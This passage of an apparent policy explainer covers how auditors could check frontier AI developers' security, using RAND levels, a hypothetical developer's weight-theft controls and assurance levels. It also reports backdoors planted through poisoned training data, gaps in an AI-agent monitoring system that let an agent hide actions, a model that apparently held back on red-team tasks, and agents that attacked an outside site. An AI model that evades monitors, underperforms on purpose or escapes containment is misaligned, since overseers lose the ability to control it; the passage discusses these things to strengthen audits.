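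Some of the required equipment may not exist. According to the draft, the security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on another processor in the same computer, and the commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. If no supplier sells equipment that meets a requirement, the auditor would have to record a gap that the developer couldn't immediately close.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed SL5 sites that companies could build immediately with proven technology. These sites would only run finished models, which makes them easier to protect than a research site, where staff change the code every day and need to experiment with the weights. A developer could therefore build an SL5 site for its customers while keeping another copy of the same weights on a research cluster at SL2. An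 auditor should rate the protection of those weights at SL2.

### What is NIST working on?

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. NIST started to fill this gap in July, when it published a draft with CAISI, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats to the infrastructure that companies use to train and run models, looks for gaps in its security, and makes basic recommendations. It responds to the Trump administration's request for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

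NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop that month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay, and a CAISI framework for data centre security. The SL3 standard may matter most for early audits because it would cover threats from criminals and disloyal employees without requiring a company to rebuild its data centres.

NIST also proposed in August 2025 to write its own overlays on SP 800-53 for organisations that use or develop AI, including those that run AI agents. Its draft Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. These documents could give an Illinois auditor a recognised way to describe a developer's controls, but they are voluntary, and someone would still have to decide which controls a company with a particular model must have.

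### What level do developers say they have reached?

Developers rarely state their position on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. He stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. An audit could provide evidence of the level each developer has reached.

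Companies that publish security levels often define their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had adopted its third level of security, with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic designed this level mainly to protect against non-state attackers and did not claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, so a reader who equated the two levels would overestimate Anthropic's protection.

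The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels, recommending higher ones for models with more dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't tell from these recommendations which level the company has reached.

### The European list of controls

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to a checklist. It borrows many of RAND's ideas, and its controls cover the following:

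- **Weights:** a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, and alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage.
- **Software that reaches the weights:** restrictions on who can use it, reviews of its code, and limits on how fast data can leave.
- **Networks and buildings:** multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, and restricted entry to data centres.
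- **People:** background checks on those who could gain access to the weights, and training to recognise insider threats.
- **Models and data:** sandboxes (closed environments that stop a model from copying itself elsewhere) and checks of training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory can use measures other than those the Code lists if they achieve the same objectives. This is sensible, because a company may have a better method, but an auditor then has to judge whether two quite different protections are equally good. The Code also expects companies to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, so a developer that changed nothing could pass one year and fail the next because its competitors had improved.

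The Code uses the term "unreleased" weights, as the laws in Illinois and California do, but it removes most of the ambiguity. Signatories must keep protecting the weights until they publish them for download or securely delete them, so the requirement clearly covers the weights behind a commercial chatbot.

### Do internal models and runaway agents belong?

A developer's most valuable model may be one it hasn't released. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI takes over more AI research, companies will earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. If an audit covered only released models, a company could keep its most powerful system outside the audit by not releasing it, even though theft of that system would be no less harmful.

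Requiring the audit to also check that a model can't escape is more controversial. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for including this check, and some controls against theft also help prevent escape. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. But their first draft has no controls specific to such models, which suggests that even specialists don't yet agree on what to require.

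An auditor can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, which passwords an agent can read, and who can shut the agent down outside working hours. These checks don't require judging the model's intentions, because the auditor can assume the worst about them. Model evaluators would assess whether the model is likely to attempt an escape.

### Does tampering during training belong?

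Security specialists usually divide their work into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping systems running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that developers and governments neglect integrity. Companies lose money when their service fails, so they have a reason to protect availability. RAND has mapped the threat of theft, but nobody has produced an equally detailed guide to tampering.

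Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests can often detect sabotage. Subversion is harder to find because an attacker can install a backdoor that lets the model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then makes it, for example, write insecure code. The most worrying form would be a model that pursued an attacker's interests without a trigger, but Banerjee and Aarne say that current models are not capable of this.

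The attacker may not need to enter the company. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get around its safeguards. They also cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic needed only 250 malicious documents to install a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

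This makes spot checks of the data nearly useless. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a billion and the auditor examines a random million, the sample has only about a 22% chance of including even one, and the auditor might not recognise it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The auditor would learn more by checking whether the company records where its data came from, keeps logs that nobody can alter, and controls who can change the training code.

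Lawmakers already treat some tampering as a security problem. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists other parts of the US defence bill that deal with tampering, including one that has the National Security Agency look for ways foreign states could steal or sabotage advanced AI. Illinois requires developers to describe their protection against unauthorised "modification" of weights. But a poisoned document changes the weights through the company's own authorised training, so a developer could argue that nobody had modified them without permission. A better clause would name training data and code.

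### Do safeguards against misuse belong?

In the strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, developers would follow security standards against "theft, misuse, or compromise". Including misuse makes sense if the audit is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, who could get them by either stealing a model or tricking it. But checking safeguards against misuse takes different skills, such as knowing which questions about a virus are dangerous, and the results go out of date whenever someone finds a new way to trick the model.

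An audit that excludes misuse would still need to cover customer access, because attackers can use a model's answers to train an imitation or try to reconstruct its weights. RAND's SL3 controls therefore include limiting the number of questions per account and blocking suspicious ones. An auditor checking for theft would ask whether a customer could get around such a limit by opening 1,000 accounts. A separate evaluation could test whether the model would help a customer build a bomb.

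### Open-weight models and smaller developers

Guarding published weights is pointless. The European Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

A developer that publishes its models' weights still needs security. Before publication, it may want to finish safety tests or decide not to release a model, and a theft would take that choice away. An intruder could also plant a backdoor that the company then distributes to millions of users and can never recall. An auditor could check that the published file is identical to the one the company tested, which takes minutes if the company kept a digital fingerprint of the tested file. The company's agents and its customers' data need the same protection as any other developer's.

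Most proposals exclude smaller developers to save them money, and they differ mainly in how they measure size. Brundage and colleagues use capability, covering models no more than a year behind the best. Their rule would include a thirty-person company with an outstanding model but exclude a giant with an outdated one. Capability tracks risk better than revenue does, but a company might not know whether it needed an audit until someone had compared its model with everyone else's. Small companies that are exempt can still adopt RAND's first two levels without hiring an auditor, because those levels consist mostly of standard products and good habits.

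### The narrow view and the broad view

On the narrow view, a security audit covers only information security, which Brundage and colleagues define as preventing failures of confidentiality or integrity that affect critical AI assets. These failures include sabotage and the theft of weights, research or customer data. Existing security auditors already know much of the work a narrow audit requires. A narrow audit also lets the law name a definite standard, so two auditors looking at the same company have a good chance of agreeing.

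The broad view adds their other three risk categories: misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms. They tested the full list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that it covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. They leave out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills among people who let AI do their thinking.

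Their whole-company audit would look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part can mislead, which they call abstraction errors:

- The auditor examines the flagship model while a riskier internal one goes unchecked.
- The company changes a filter or gives a model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
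- Each component is safe separately, but the combination is not. For example, a harmless model might become dangerous as part of an agent that can run programs.
- The public product is secure, but the training servers behind it are not.

A narrow audit can avoid the last of these errors by covering every place where weights are stored. The third error is much more likely, because a security auditor might approve a system's security controls without examining what the system can do.

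The broad audit is expensive and could draw attention away from security. If an auditor divides 120 weeks of work equally among the four categories, security gets 30. Some of the subjects also have few accepted standards. An auditor can measure a company's encryption against a published specification, but would struggle to say how much emotional dependence on a chatbot is too much. A broader team also means more people with access to the company's secrets, any of whom a spy could bribe.

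Brundage and colleagues compare their categories with current rules and conclude that companies' own policies, the California and New York laws, and the European Code all fully include information security. This overstates what the two state laws cover. The paper's definition of information security includes research and customer data, while California's cybersecurity clause mentions only unreleased weights. A legislator relying on the comparison might think the laws already cover everything in the narrow audit, but even that audit needs a broader clause.

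A law could avoid some of the drawbacks of the broad view by requiring a separate opinion on each category. The security opinion would cover theft, tampering and the containment of agents, and would have its own standard and a minimum amount of audit work. Specialists could assess misuse and social harms, and a company couldn't use good results in those categories to obscure weak security.

The table sorts the possible subjects of an audit by how commonly they appear in the laws, bills, standards and research proposals. Some of these documents include a subject only as part of a wider duty.

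| How widely included | Subject | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every proposal | Theft of unreleased model weights | The White House accord does not list it among its aims |
| Nearly every proposal | Direct alteration of weights by insiders or outsiders | RAND's 2024 levels concern theft only |
| Nearly every proposal | Access controls, staff, and the sites that hold weights | The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act do not spell out physical security |
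| Some | Research methods and source code | Covered by the SL5 draft, the Pentagon's framework, and Brundage and colleagues; missing from the state laws' cybersecurity clauses |
| Some | Poisoned training data | Covered by the European Code, the SL5 draft and the Pentagon's framework |
| Some | Suppliers and cloud hosts | Most detailed in RAND's study and the SL5 draft |
| Some | Containment of agents and internal models | Central to the White House accord; the SL5 draft has no specific controls yet |
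| Some | Safeguards against misuse by customers | Usually part of a wider safety audit |
| Few | Customers' data | Included by Brundage and colleagues; other laws on privacy may apply |
| Few | Emotional dependence and similar social harms | Included by Brundage and colleagues, and partly by the European Code |
| Few | Weights that the developer has already published | Checking for tampering would still be useful |
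| Few | Developers well behind the frontier | Most proposals exclude them by computing power, revenue, spending or capability |

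## How would the auditor test whether the protections work?

An auditor can read a company's documents, ask its staff what they do, and try out the protections. NIST calls these methods examine, interview and test in SP 800-53A, its assessment guide for the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft builds on.

Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so the example that follows is hypothetical. Alder is an invented developer whose best model has one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Alder stores each parameter in one byte, so the file takes up one terabyte. In its frontier AI framework, Alder promises three things: two employees approve every grant of access to the weights, the servers that hold them send out no more than 10 megabits of data a second, and the security team investigates any alarm about an unusual transfer within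 an hour. An auditor has to judge how well Alder protected its weights in 2028. The work might go in this order:

1. Agree on the standard and the attackers to consider.
2. Map the company's systems.
3. Read its policies.
4. Interview its staff.
5. Sample its records.
6. Test individual controls.
7. Try to break in, with permission.
8. Rate the findings.
9. Check the repairs.
10. Write the report.

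### Agreeing on the attackers and mapping the systems

The auditor first needs a threat model, which describes the attackers the protections should stop, their goals and their resources. Alder and its auditor choose RAND's SL3, the level meant to withstand criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees. If they had left out disloyal employees, the auditor would have skipped many of the hardest tests and Alder would have looked safer.

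They should also write down in advance which results would count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend this because a bad result is too easy to explain away afterwards, which is also why scientists register a study's methods before running it. But they also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. The contract with Alder could therefore fix the criteria for failure while leaving the list of systems open.

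The developer could do some of the preparation. In the strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, a company registers its models, assesses itself and submits a security plan, which officials review before they inspect anything. The auditor then starts with specific claims to check.

Next, the auditor finds out what there is to protect and how data can get in and out. Alder's network diagram shows one connection leaving the building where Alder keeps the weights, with the promised limit of 10 megabits a second. The auditor compares the diagram with the cables in the building and the telephone companies' bills, and discovers a backup connection that carries a gigabit a second and doesn't have that limit.

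Gaps like this are easy to miss because the control itself works. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Someone who examined only the monitored traffic could have concluded that OpenAI was watching its agents closely, without learning that some of the traffic was not monitored.

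### How much time does a slow connection buy?

Alder's weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second, but only about 2.2 hours over the backup connection, which runs at a gigabit a second.

These figures assume that the thief uses one connection at full speed without interruption and copies the whole file without compressing it. A thief who first compressed the weights to half their size would need half the time. One who found ten connections, each with its own limit of 10 megabits a second, could finish in about 22 hours. The auditor should therefore ask whether the limit applies to each connection or to all of them together.

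The limit also gives Alder time to stop a theft only if someone watches the alarms. Suppose a theft begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks at the alarm until 9 a.m. on Monday. Over the slow connection, the thief has copied about 28% of the file by then, and Alder can still stop the rest. Over the backup connection, the thief had the whole file by 8:15 p.m. on Friday. If nobody reads the alarm for ten days, the thief gets the whole file over the slow connection too.

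### Policies, interviews and samples

Alder's written policy repeats the promise to investigate alarms within an hour. The auditor interviews the engineers who were on duty at weekends, separately and without their managers. Two of them say that they ignore the alarm because it goes off during every software update. The policy is good, but these engineers don't follow it at weekends, when a thief would be most likely to strike.

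The auditor then checks the records. Alder granted access to its weights 2,000 times during the year. Software can check in seconds whether each grant has two approvals, so there is no reason to check only some of them. Deciding whether each person needed access takes human judgement, so the auditor might examine a sample. NIST's lowest level of coverage is a representative sample, and assessors can choose a higher level.

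If 5% of the grants were improper, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>) of including at least one. This assumes that the auditor chooses at random from a complete list and can recognise an improper grant. The calculation would not hold if Alder chose the 59 itself, or if its list left out access that staff had obtained through an emergency procedure.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that rare events didn't happen. If 1% of the grants were improper, a sample of 59 records would include an improper one only about 45% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 records to raise that to 95%. If only one of the 2,000 grants was improper, and a thief used it, the sample of 59 would have about a 3% chance of including it. Random sampling is good at finding sloppy habits, but to find a theft, the auditor should search for suspicious patterns, such as access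 at unusual hours or by someone who was about to leave the company.

### Did the control work all year?

A control can be well designed and still fail for part of the year. Accountants make this distinction with two standard types of SOC 2 report, which many cloud and software companies commission to reassure their customers about security. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, only a Type 2 report tests how well controls operated, using random samples from across the period.

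Suppose Alder's engineers switched off the limit on outgoing data in September to move files to a new site, and forgot to switch it back on for 30 days. An auditor who checked the setting on one random day of the year would have about an 8% chance of finding it off. The auditor could find the gap by reading the year's log of changes to the setting, provided that Alder kept one and the engineers could not edit it.

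A lack of records can itself be a problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* stresses that a company needs a reliable system of records to prove that its controls operated throughout the period. If Alder deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in January can't say much about whether its controls worked in the spring. The auditor should report this as a limit on the evidence and not assume that they worked.

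The unlimited backup connection is a failure of design. Even if Alder had kept the limit on its main connection every day, a thief could still have used the backup. An auditor who tested only whether the control operated as Alder intended would have found no problem.

### Trying the controls

An experiment can answer some questions faster than documents can. The auditor could ask an employee to request access to the weights with only one approval and see whether the software refuses. To test the alarm, the auditor could create a harmless one-terabyte file, start copying it out of the building on a Saturday night, and time how long it takes someone to call. If nobody calls until Monday, that is better evidence about weekend monitoring than anything in the interviews.

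The alarm test measures people and equipment together, but it only works if the staff on duty don't know it is coming. A senior manager has to know, so the company doesn't call the police or shut down a service its customers depend on. The auditor should also repeat the test at different times, because a single quick response could be luck.

### Breaking in with permission

A penetration test goes further by letting skilled testers look for any route to the weights, including routes that nobody thought to protect. The testers and the company first agree on which systems are off limits, how to stop the test, and what the testers must do if they come across customers' data. To prove they reached the weights, the testers could copy a marked dummy file that Alder has placed beside the real ones, which avoids creating another copy of the weights themselves.

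If Alder's testers make ten attempts and all of them fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be fairly high. If it were 26%, ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.74<sup>10</sup> is about 0.05. Statisticians would therefore give about 26% as the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, equally likely to succeed, and similar to what a real attacker would do. Real tests rarely meet these conditions. If the same team makes all ten attempts, it may overlook the same weakness ten times. If the testers try ten different methods, such as a forged email, a stolen laptop and a visit to the data centre disguised as a repairman, they learn about more routes but try each one only once. Alder would usually benefit more from varied attempts,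 as long as nobody presents ten failed attempts as a measurement of its risk.

Testers now use AI models to search for weaknesses, so they can afford to try many more attacks. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside security firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's own models alongside its staff to test its defences. But different models find different flaws. The security firm Echo gave three leading models the same open-source code, and they reported 121 potential flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Only one flaw appeared on all three lists, and a single model had reported 100 of them. Echo ran each model only once and did not confirm most of the flaws, so the exact figures matter less than the lack of overlap. A clean result from one model is weak evidence that an attacker using another would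 find nothing.

An AI model used as a tester might also not try its hardest. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The auditor could guard against it by planting a few known weaknesses and checking whether the model finds them.

### From findings to a report

The auditor now has to decide how serious each finding about Alder is. The ignored alarm might count as a moderate problem if the slow connection were the only way out. But the alarm and the backup connection together mean a disloyal employee could copy the weights in an evening without anyone noticing before Monday. The auditor should therefore rate combinations of weaknesses as well as individual ones, because an attacker would use them together.

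Alder then puts a limit on the backup connection, which takes an afternoon, and the auditor can check the fix by repeating the dummy transfer. A change in staff behavior takes longer to verify. If Alder stops the false alarms and retrains its weekend staff, the auditor would need to look at several weekends of alarms before concluding that the staff now respond.

Unless the auditor verifies the company's fixes, readers have only the company's word that it has fixed anything. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found an AI agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their summary in October.

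Before the report is final, the company should get a chance to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see what changed and why. Their model report covers what the auditor examined and left out, how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, the reasoning behind them, and what the company should do next. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do. Otherwise Alder could improve its result by keeping the auditor out of its least secure server room.

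### How much confidence does the audit deserve?

Two auditors could both report that Alder protects its weights well, one after reading its policies for three weeks and the other after spending a year in its offices. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. AALs measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whereas RAND's security levels measure how strong the protection is. An audit with a high AAL could therefore conclude that a company's security is very weak.

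The costs in the table are the paper's own loose estimates, and it calls them very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says, including its account of training | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards |
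| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures |
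| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and relevant staff; decisions as they happen; internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed; changes that make earlier findings invalid |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, tests of the hardware, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to defeat the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

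At AAL-1, an auditor would probably repeat Alder's description of its approval rule without checking whether staff follow it. An auditor with API access can see how a model behaves but learns almost nothing about who can copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues note that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, but it is too little for a security audit.

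An AAL-2 audit would include most of the work described above. The auditor could find the ignored alarms and the improper grants, but would find the backup connection only if they happened to examine that building, and could miss an extra copy of the weights that a manager was hiding. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected it to become feasible by mid-2026, once companies had agreed on methods and how to protect their secrets.

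The METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring doesn't fit neatly into either level. It lasted only three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but each organisation sent a researcher who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The review covered only one system. An auditor with little time and a narrow assignment can't draw a conclusion about a whole company, even with good access.

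### Why aren't the two highest levels possible yet?

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The main obstacle is proving that the records are complete. At AAL-2 the auditor can check whether they are accurate, but at the higher levels the auditor also has to know that the company has handed over all the records that matter. Small actions can have large consequences. For example, someone can switch off a safeguard in a second or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and Alder's logs could be accurate without recording either.

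Some proposed remedies are simple, such as paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal a hidden project. Others need technology that isn't ready. Accounting for all of a company's computing power could expose a secret training run, but is hard to do accurately. Researchers are also working on "proof of training", which would let a developer demonstrate how it used its computers to produce a particular model.

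A second obstacle is that the most useful evidence is often the most secret. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but such proofs still take too much computing power to be practical for large models. Researchers have also run evaluations inside secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part, but the evaluations covered only small systems that no customers use.

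The third obstacle is monitoring the company after the inspection ends. Auditors could work permanently inside the company, as government supervisors do at the most important American banks and at nuclear power plants. Automated equipment could also continuously send them a limited set of agreed information. At AAL-4, independent teams would attack this equipment as well, because a company that wanted to deceive its auditors would start with it.

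Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think it may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China. A national security audit can be useful with less certainty than that. Even an AAL-2 audit would have caught most of Alder's problems, since they came from carelessness and nobody was trying to hide them.

### Who decides what counts as a pass?

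Suppose the auditor finds one improper grant among the 59 and no sign of theft. There is no agreement on whether this counts as a pass. Brundage and colleagues write that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted, and none is detailed enough. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI itself argued that its recent incidents showed the need for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry.

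If a regulator limited the percentage of access grants that could be improper, companies would work towards that percentage. Under a 5% limit, a company with six improper grants out of 100 would fail. It could pass the next year by issuing another 100 harmless grants, which would lower the rate to 3% without making the weights any safer. A rule that no employee may hold access for more than 30 days without a new approval would be harder to manipulate, because it applies to each grant separately.

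Until there is an agreed standard, the auditor should report the facts behind the verdict so that a regulator can form its own opinion. For example, the auditor should write "One of 59 randomly chosen access grants was improper, and the alarm test got a response after 38 hours" rather than just "Controls were generally effective."

### Can anyone imitate a foreign intelligence service?

A private testing firm can't reproduce the attackers that the higher security levels address. A team of five working for six weeks puts in 30 person-weeks. The SL5 draft describes 1,000 experts working for years, which would be about 100,000 person-weeks over two years. Testers also can't legally blackmail an engineer or threaten somebody's family, and few could tamper with a shipment of chips.

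The auditor can get around this by assuming that the attacker has already succeeded at the first stage. The auditor gives the testers an engineer's password and laptop and asks how far they can get. If they reach the weights within a day, Alder's security depends on no engineer ever making a mistake or taking a bribe. If they get nowhere after a month, at least one further layer has held against people of their ability. This test shows what would happen after a spy obtained the password, but not how likely a spy is to obtain it.

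Mitch and colleagues include compulsory government penetration tests in their strictest scheme, and also suggest that developers could get more access to government testers voluntarily. Government testers may know methods that private firms don't, which makes them the most realistic substitute available for a real adversary. But they would have only weeks to test defences that a real adversary could study for years. A successful break-in would prove that a company falls short of SL4 or SL5, but a company could withstand the test without having reached that level.

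### How long do the findings last?

Developers change their software, staff and models constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. Their summary, published on 22 October, described the system as it had been three months earlier.

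The audit report should at least include the dates it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers 16 February to 16 March. A reader in December can see that the findings are old and ask what has changed.

Brundage and colleagues would go further and attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when a condition no longer holds. The auditor's opinion on Alder might apply only while all the weights stay in the two buildings examined and Alder keeps the same approval software. If Alder moved a copy to a third building in March, the opinion would no longer cover that copy until somebody checked the new site. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule for withdrawing favourable findings is a legal version of this idea.

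It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to invalidate an audit. If every software update did, Alder's report would expire within a week, and its engineers might delay urgent security fixes to keep the report valid. If only a completely new data centre counted, dozens of small changes could together weaken the protections without triggering a review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on a threshold.

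How often an auditor should look depends on how fast the thing in question changes. The table compares the three main approaches.

| Approach | What it suits | How it could fail at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every six or twelve months | Management, staff training, buildings, the handling of incidents | Engineers connect an unprotected server in February and the auditor arrives in December |
| Review after a particular event | New models, large training runs, new data centres, security incidents | Alder doesn't notice the incident, or decides that it is too minor to report |
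| Continuous automatic monitoring | Network settings, access rights, new copies of the weights, outgoing data | Nobody responds to the alerts, or someone switches the monitoring off |

Yearly audits give the auditor time to interview people and understand how the company makes decisions, which software can't do. A careful auditor can also work out from records what happened during the year, but an auditor who learns in December that someone stole the weights in February can't undo the theft.

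Reviews after events are faster, but they depend on someone recognising the event. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could begin only after Hugging Face had discovered the break-in and OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A better rule could require a review each time a model moves from one stage to the next, such as from research to internal use or from internal use to release to customers. The company plans these moves in advance and can't overlook them, and the protections around the model change at the same moment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for each of these stages, with closed test environments for research and close monitoring for internal use.

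Continuous monitoring would have revealed within minutes that Alder had switched off its limit on outgoing data. But the auditor would then have to audit the monitoring system too. CNA reports that METR and Redwood found two settings in OpenAI's system that could switch off monitoring for new agents. If an outside auditor receives an automatic feed, the company should therefore send a regular signal even when nothing has happened, and the auditor should treat a missing signal as a warning.

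The three approaches work best together. Alder's auditor could visit once a year, return whenever the company opens a new site or trains a much more capable model, and receive an automatic notice of every new copy of the weights. The notices cost little once the software exists, but the audit firm needs someone on duty at all hours to read them.

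## How would an audit differ from red-teaming and outside model evaluation?

Outsiders regularly test frontier models, but they mostly measure what a model can do and how it behaves. A security audit would judge how well the company protects its models, data and systems. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside researchers work inside the companies, with some of the access an auditor would need. OpenAI's outside researchers are studying its models' behaviour and the systems that monitor that behaviour. None of their published assignments includes checking whether someone could steal the model weights.

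### What do outsiders test today?

Red-teaming often starts inside the company, where employees try to get dangerous answers out of a model, or switch off its safeguards and give it hacking tasks, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers also use contractors such as Irregular, a security company that gives OpenAI's models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. These exercises resemble a penetration test, but the model is the attacker and the target is simulated, whereas a penetration test of a developer targets the company's real computers.

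A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a security flaw. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, paid one to a researcher who found that one of its public web tools could expose unpublished results. Bounty hunters work from outside, so they are well placed to find a flaw in a public website but would rarely learn that an engineer had kept access to model weights after changing jobs.

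Governments test models before release. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US testing centre, models with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The government did not disclose the agreements' details, but the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testing without safeguards shows roughly what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but not how hard the copy would be to steal. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the president could force developers to take part under existing law. Government testers sometimes look beyond capability. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work on deploying AI securely.

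METR also evaluates models before release, and in 2026 it published summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research, another evaluator, studies whether models covertly work against their developers.

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. For a 2025 report on sabotage, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR's 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a report that relied on confidential evidence, such as a staff survey, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. These reviews resemble the half of an audit that verifies a company's claims, although a report about sabotage by a model contains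 few claims about who can enter the data centre.

General security certificates cover the company's own defences. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report describes the controls on a particular service for its customers. In both cases the company decides what the assessor examines. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate for the servers that answer customers' questions while its research cluster, which holds copies of the same weights, goes unexamined. Neither standard requires the assessor to determine whether a foreign intelligence service could break in.

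Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. They placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of confidence.

### What did the UK's tests of Claude Mythos Preview measure?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

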